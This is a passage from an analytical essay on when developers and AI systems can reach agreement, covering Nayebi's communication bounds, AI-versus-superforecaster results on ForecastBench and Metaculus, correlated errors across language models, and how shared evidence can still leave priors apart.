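For two agents, one function and D possible states, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, puts the number of messages at no more than the order of

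D + 1/(ε²δ²).

If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a patient completely, D is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so the first is about a hundred times as large. Ten more facts would multiply the first term by 1,024 and leave the second unchanged. The formula omits constants, so these figures aren't numbers of messages, and their ratio is only a rough guide. Agents who already share a prior can skip the first stage, so the D term applies only when priors differ.

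This bound looks too high. The doctor and the model could share all 20 facts in 20 one-bit messages, leaving nothing more to exchange. The bound is so large because it allows for conversations in which each exchange of estimates rules out very few possibilities.

### Does agreement have to take this long?

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on communication. The most general one, which covers every possible protocol, shows that some problems with N agents and M functions require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. He concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems, because each added value requires more communication. For one doctor, one model and one question, however, the formula gives only a few bits at ε = 0.1. The proof in the earlier version also gives all the agents the same uniform prior, so they need to communicate only because they have different information.

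A stronger lower bound includes D multiplied by the prior distance. It applies only to protocols that construct the common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. A yes or no answer to "Is there a lump?" exceeds this limit because it rules out some states. The bound therefore doesn't show that a doctor and a model need a long conversation if they can answer such questions directly.

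If agents with limited computing power have to learn each other's priors by sampling, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin, where ν is the distance between the priors. If two priors differ only about a condition that affects one patient in a million, the agents may need about a million samples to notice. The developer who left a rare kind of urn out of her sampler had a similar problem.

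Nayebi also calculates how long limited agents would need to imitate perfect Bayesians. For two agents who share a prior and accept very loose tolerances of 0.5, his upper bound on the number of computing steps has about 19 trillion digits. Such a high bound mostly shows that this method of imitation is impractical, and it is little help in estimating how long an actual exchange would take.

### Is the constructed prior a compromise?

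The agents may not meet in the middle, even though the phrase "constructing a common prior" suggests that they do. A case with four states shows this. Ann can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}. Ben can recognise states 1 and 4, but can't tell 2 from 3.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben's prior | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Constructed prior | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

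A prior can reproduce Ann's posteriors only if it makes states 1 and 2 equally likely and states 3 and 4 equally likely. It can reproduce Ben's only if it makes state 2 three times as likely as state 3. Only the constructed prior meets all these conditions, but it gives "state 1 or 2" a probability of 0.75, although Ann started at 0.50 and Ben at 0.40.

The constructed prior exists because Ann's and Ben's cells overlap too little for their posteriors to conflict. Nayebi's proof uses a result by Hellman and the game theorist Dov Samet that any posteriors fit a common prior once the agents' partitions have enough cells. In the worst case, the agents have to continue until everyone knows the exact state. They then agree about everything, so any prior fits.

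So the algorithm waits until the agents have learned enough that the differences between their priors no longer show in their posteriors, without reconciling their original beliefs. This gives them a common prior only in Gul's second sense, as a way of writing down what they believe now. It also changes what the guarantee of agreement with probability 1 − δ means. In Aaronson's theorem, that probability is calculated under the prior the agents share, but here it seems to be calculated under a prior that neither of them started with.

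Sometimes no common prior ever appears. In the urn example, the developer and the system each worked out the other's draw and ended at 0.5 and 0.8. They had nothing left to tell each other, and no single prior could produce both numbers from the same evidence, so the first stage of the algorithm would never end. Nayebi argues that as long as two agents disagree, a message will eventually surprise one of them and rule out some states. That is true if they share a prior, but a system that knows the developer's prior and her evidence can predict exactly what she will say, so it learns nothing from her message. The theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption, that the agents' combined information comes close to identifying the true state.

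### Knowing how the other side sorts the cases

Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that the agents' information partitions are common knowledge. Aaronson explains that messages would otherwise be useless, because neither agent would know how to update on them. When the model outputs 30%, the doctor has to work out in which states it would have output 30%. If their priors differ, she also needs to know the model's prior. Nayebi drops the assumption that agents share a prior, so his agents have to know one another's priors. In his version for agents with limited computing power, they can sample from one another's priors. The two sides in the urn example didn't know each other's priors, and they ended up swapping them.

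The usual defence of common knowledge is that a complete description of a state includes what every agent knows in that state. This is hard to accept for a doctor and a neural network. The description would have to cover how the network responds to the patient's scan and how the doctor interprets the patient's reaction to touch, so there would be far more than 2²⁰ states. Nobody, including the network's developers, could list the cells into which it sorts patients. If they could, the model could output the patient's cell, and there would be no need to exchange estimates.

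For conversation calibration, the doctor needs to know how often patients turned out to be ill when the model's estimate was 30% and she responded with 60%. She can learn this from enough past cases without knowing how the model works or whether it has a prior.

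## Models and people forecasting the same events

In forecasting contests, people and language models give probabilities for future events such as elections, wars and price changes, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. None of these contests set out to recruit the models' developers, so members of the public, skilled forecasters and betting markets have to stand in for them.

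### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the contest that supplied most of Filbry and colleagues' questions. Every two weeks, a program picks questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in training. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on the answer or estimate it. The program makes the rest from public data, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. Questions from markets and forecasting sites need one forecast each, while those made from data need up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

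For comparison, the organisers surveyed 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier contests. Each person forecast 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and from about the halfway point they could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so their median partly reflects that exchange. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

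Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder. The organisers therefore adjust for difficulty. On market questions they subtract the Brier score of the market price, taken on the day the forecasts were due, and convert the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(B − B_market + C)).

Here B is the forecaster's Brier score, B_market is the market's score on the same questions, and C is the market's average score over all questions. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. C is 0.0769, so the superforecasters' index is 75.6. A perfect forecaster would get 100, and an uninformed guess would get 50, according to Epoch AI.

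*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026. They seem to have done so a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Earlier that month, the superforecasters were still first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post on the company Lightning Rod's blog. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was close behind. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce such a gap 41% of the time. On market questions alone, the AI system had overtaken the superforecasters. By 11 August it led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an unreviewed analysis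 by a forum user.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison gets less reliable over time. The institute has announced a new round with them for autumn 2026.

### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which new and experienced forecasters predict the answers to new topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). An AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

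The Cup attracts hundreds of entrants, but not necessarily the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus also runs a more controlled contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

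### Equal accuracy is not agreement

Suppose a developer gives each of 100 bills a 70% chance of passing, her system gives each of them 90%, and 80 pass. Both forecasts are ten percentage points away from the observed frequency, so both have a Brier score of 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.17. The developer and her system would tie on a leaderboard, although their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points on every bill.

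The original ForecastBench partly counted agreement with the crowd as accuracy. Until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This was a sensible stopgap, because crowds tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches, but a system that disagreed with the crowd scored worse before anyone knew who was right.

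We can't tell from the current standings how far the superforecasters' probabilities are from those of the leading models, because the two groups have never answered the same questions. For models and markets, we can calculate a minimum distance. The index is 100 minus a forecaster's typical distance from the outcomes in percentage points (the root mean square, adjusted for difficulty). In Dominus's figures, the market price is 27.7 points from the outcomes, and the institute's test models are 48.5 points from them when they don't see any price. The models' forecasts and the market price must therefore be at least 20.8 points apart on a typical market question.

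When the prompt includes a market price, the typical distance from the outcomes falls to 31.9 points, and the minimum distance from the crowd falls to about four. Some models stay much closer to the price than others. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point.

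Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95. Any two of these must also resemble each other, with a correlation on the same questions of at least 0.95² − (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.8. These high correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where almost any informed forecaster would come close. Correlation also ignores a constant gap, so a system that always added ten points to the price would have a correlation of 1 with it.

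### What search changes

If a developer and a system disagree because one has read something the other hasn't, letting the system search for news should bring their forecasts closer. Most of the evidence on search is about accuracy rather than agreement, and it is mixed. In the first ForecastBench tests, adding recent news articles didn't help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score when given the market price worsened slightly, from 0.122 to 0.127. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), however, calls effective search arguably the most critical part of forecasting. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and the differences in their scores could be due to chance. Perhaps it matters whether a system can search, but not which search engine it uses.

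Search also makes agreement harder to interpret, because a model that can search can find the market price. If its forecasts are closer to people's, it might have found the facts they relied on, or only their forecasts. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when the central bank had given no signal, and were right. It argues that an AI anchored to market trackers couldn't have done the same, because its forecast changes whenever the market moves. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for any system that does rely on such trackers.

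### Copying, averaging and inference

Early work on forecasting with language models mainly tested whether they could match people. According to Karger and colleagues, Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that a pool of 12 models rivalled the human forecasters in one tournament, though there were too few questions for the result to be conclusive. ForecastBench made it possible to compare a model's accuracy with and without a human forecast. In its first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score was 0.136 without the crowd's forecast and 0.122 with it.

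Dominus compared many such pairs, in which the institute's test models answered the same questions with and without the price. The price improved the results in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points on the index. Even with the price, the models scored only 68.1, while repeating it unchanged would have scored 70.9. A Bayesian with a sound prior wouldn't expect to do worse than the price, since she could always repeat it. The models moved a long way towards the human forecast, but their departures from it mostly made it worse.

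(Dominus also says that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they were shown. That test actually uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the one in the prompts. Measured against the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a copier.)

A model that moves towards the human forecast may be copying it, averaging it with its own, or inferring what evidence people must have had. The urn with an unknown majority shows how these differ. Suppose a model and a person both start at 0.5 for "mostly red", and each privately draws a red ball, so both report 2/3. A model that copies or averages stays at 2/3. A Bayesian model infers that the person must also have drawn red, updates on both draws and moves to 0.8, which is higher than either report.

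But if the person had been looking at the same ball as the model, 2/3 would have been the right answer. Inference therefore depends on where the other forecast came from, while copying and averaging use only the number. A researcher could test whether a model is drawing inferences by keeping the human forecast fixed and varying what the prompt says about its origin. If it is, it should respond differently to "they read the article you have just read" and "they interviewed the committee".

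An improvement in accuracy doesn't show which procedure a model used. Averaging forecasts reduces errors for the same reason that pooling networks with different seeds does, and a weak forecaster can improve greatly by copying a good market. Neither requires the model to have any view about people's evidence, let alone their prior. A forecast close to the market price also doesn't prove that the model copied it. Dominus points out that outside teams don't publish their prompts, and some of their systems may be looking up a live price.

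The human forecasters had the market prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." When people and models start from the same published number, their agreement may come more from that number than from a shared prior.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate forecasters will agree on many questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, removed this effect by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the other Stanford's Helm.

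| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added eight points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, the fitted relationship implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, with no publicly stated connection between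 them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong answers to a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of those who get it wrong. If two models err independently, they will choose the same wrong answer 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%, of the time when both are wrong. That is only six points below Helm's average of 60%, and people might choose the same wrong answers too. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the figure, especially for accurate models, because two models that gave the same right answer would both be marked wrong.

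Other work makes it less likely that these explanations are complete. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which Wenger and Kenett (2025) used creative tasks, which have no answer key. The study found that language models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were. Kim and colleagues also describe a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) that adjusts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

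Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in a task without a right answer. They had 20 models rate how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65 on average. The team then simulated a job market in which 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, since any competent judge would reject some applicants as unsuitable. But the correlated deviations show that the models' ratings also tended to differ in the same way from those of the people who wrote the criteria.

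### Why models may converge on one another and not on their developers

The researchers who rated the applicants weren't the models' developers, but their position was similar. They knew what they wanted, put it into a prompt, and got 20 sets of ratings that differed from their own in similar ways.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Their developers have read only a tiny part of it, but they also know things that nobody has published. Suppose every newspaper gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, while a developer has heard from a senator that the bill lacks the votes and puts the chance at 30%. Two systems trained on the newspapers will both forecast about 70%. As companies collect more of the available text, there is less reason for their systems' forecasts to differ, but that text still won't include the senator's private remark.

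The systems might also share tendencies that don't come from information about the bill. Their developers use similar architectures and objectives, and select models by their scores on the same tests. These choices can give the systems similar tendencies where the text doesn't settle a question, although the developers never compared those tendencies with their own beliefs. The runs that differed only in their seeds showed how much small models can still disagree after training on identical text, so common data can't be the only cause of the agreement between large ones.

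A developer who treats agreement between systems as confirmation may therefore count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a model's prediction of "pass" moved her from even odds to 73%. A second, independent model with the same record and the same prediction would move her to 88%, but if the second model always repeats the first, she should stay at 73%. Pooling forecasts has the same problem. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, compared with 0.26 for the top ten. Shared errors would not cancel out in the larger team as independent errors largely would, but that team also contained many weak bots, which alone could explain its score.

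Using one model to check another doesn't solve this. When Kim and colleagues used a model in place of an answer key, it marked other models' wrong answers as right if it had made the same mistakes. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

In news reports, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, says he treats the company's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. This is reasonable even if he and the AI don't share a prior.

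### When unlimited evidence doesn't settle the question

If a developer and a system read the same news for long enough, the theorem on merging guarantees, under its conditions, that they will come to predict the same news, but they can still disagree forever about what it means.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) recounts a result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz. Two agents who see the same endless sequence of signals will reach the same conclusion if they are certain how often each signal appears under each hypothesis and the hypotheses imply different frequencies. An arbitrarily small doubt about those frequencies can prevent this. In Acemoglu et al.'s example, the agents' final beliefs differ whatever sequence of signals they see.

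In a simpler example, a developer and a system both give a bill a 50% chance of passing some years from now. They read the same stream of reports, each favourable or unfavourable. The developer expects 59% to 61% of the reports to be favourable if the bill is going to pass, and 39% to 41% if it is going to fail. The system expects the reports to be more informative, with 69% to 71% favourable if the bill is going to pass and 29% to 31% if it is going to fail. Both also allow a 1% chance that the reports are unrelated to the outcome, in which case any share of favourable reports from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

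Let s be the share of favourable reports in the long run. Bayes' rule gives

final odds of passing = prior odds × f_pass(s) / f_fail(s),

where f_pass(s) is the density the agent gives to s if the bill will pass, and f_fail(s) is the density if it will fail. Inside an expected range, the density is 0.99/0.02 + 0.01, or 49.51. Outside, it is 0.01.

Suppose s is 60%. The developer's odds are 49.51/0.01, or about 5,000 to 1, so she is practically certain that the bill will pass. For the system, 60% lies outside both ranges, which implies that the reports were meaningless. Its odds are 0.01/0.01, so its forecast returns to 50%.

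| Reports read | Favourable | Developer's probability | System's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | over 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 600 | over 99% | 50% |

After a hundred reports, the two forecasters nearly agree, because 60 favourable reports could still be an unlucky draw from a stream that is 70% favourable. After a thousand, bad luck can no longer explain a 60% share, and the additional shared evidence has made the forecasters disagree more, though both now expect about 60% of future reports to be favourable, as the merging theorem implies.

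If the system had no doubt about its ranges, the disagreement would disappear. It would have to attribute the 60% to chance, and since 60% is much closer to 70% than to 30%, it would become certain that the bill will pass. Reducing the doubt from 1% to one in a million only increases the number of reports needed before the system abandons its ranges. Before the first report, the developer is about 99% sure that she will end up knowing the answer while the system ends up at 50%, and the system expects the reverse.

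Both updated correctly from the same starting probability for the bill, but they have different priors about how reports relate to bills. With many bills, the outcomes would soon correct the system's prior, because bills with 60% favourable reports would keep passing. When a question comes up only once and resolves late, that feedback comes too late to use.

The contests cover few questions about events years away. ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but Karger and colleagues compared people and models only on forecasts for dates up to 180 days away. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Riviere thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. On a question like when superhuman AI will arrive, a developer and a system may both read every new test result and still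 disagree about how much the tests reveal.

A developer can check for this before the outcome is known. Besides asking the system how likely the bill is to pass, she can ask what share of reports it would expect to be favourable if the bill were going to pass, and what share if it were going to fail. In the example, the system would answer about 70% and 30%, where she would have said 60% and 40%. She would then know that they interpret the evidence differently, even though they gave the bill the same probability of passing.
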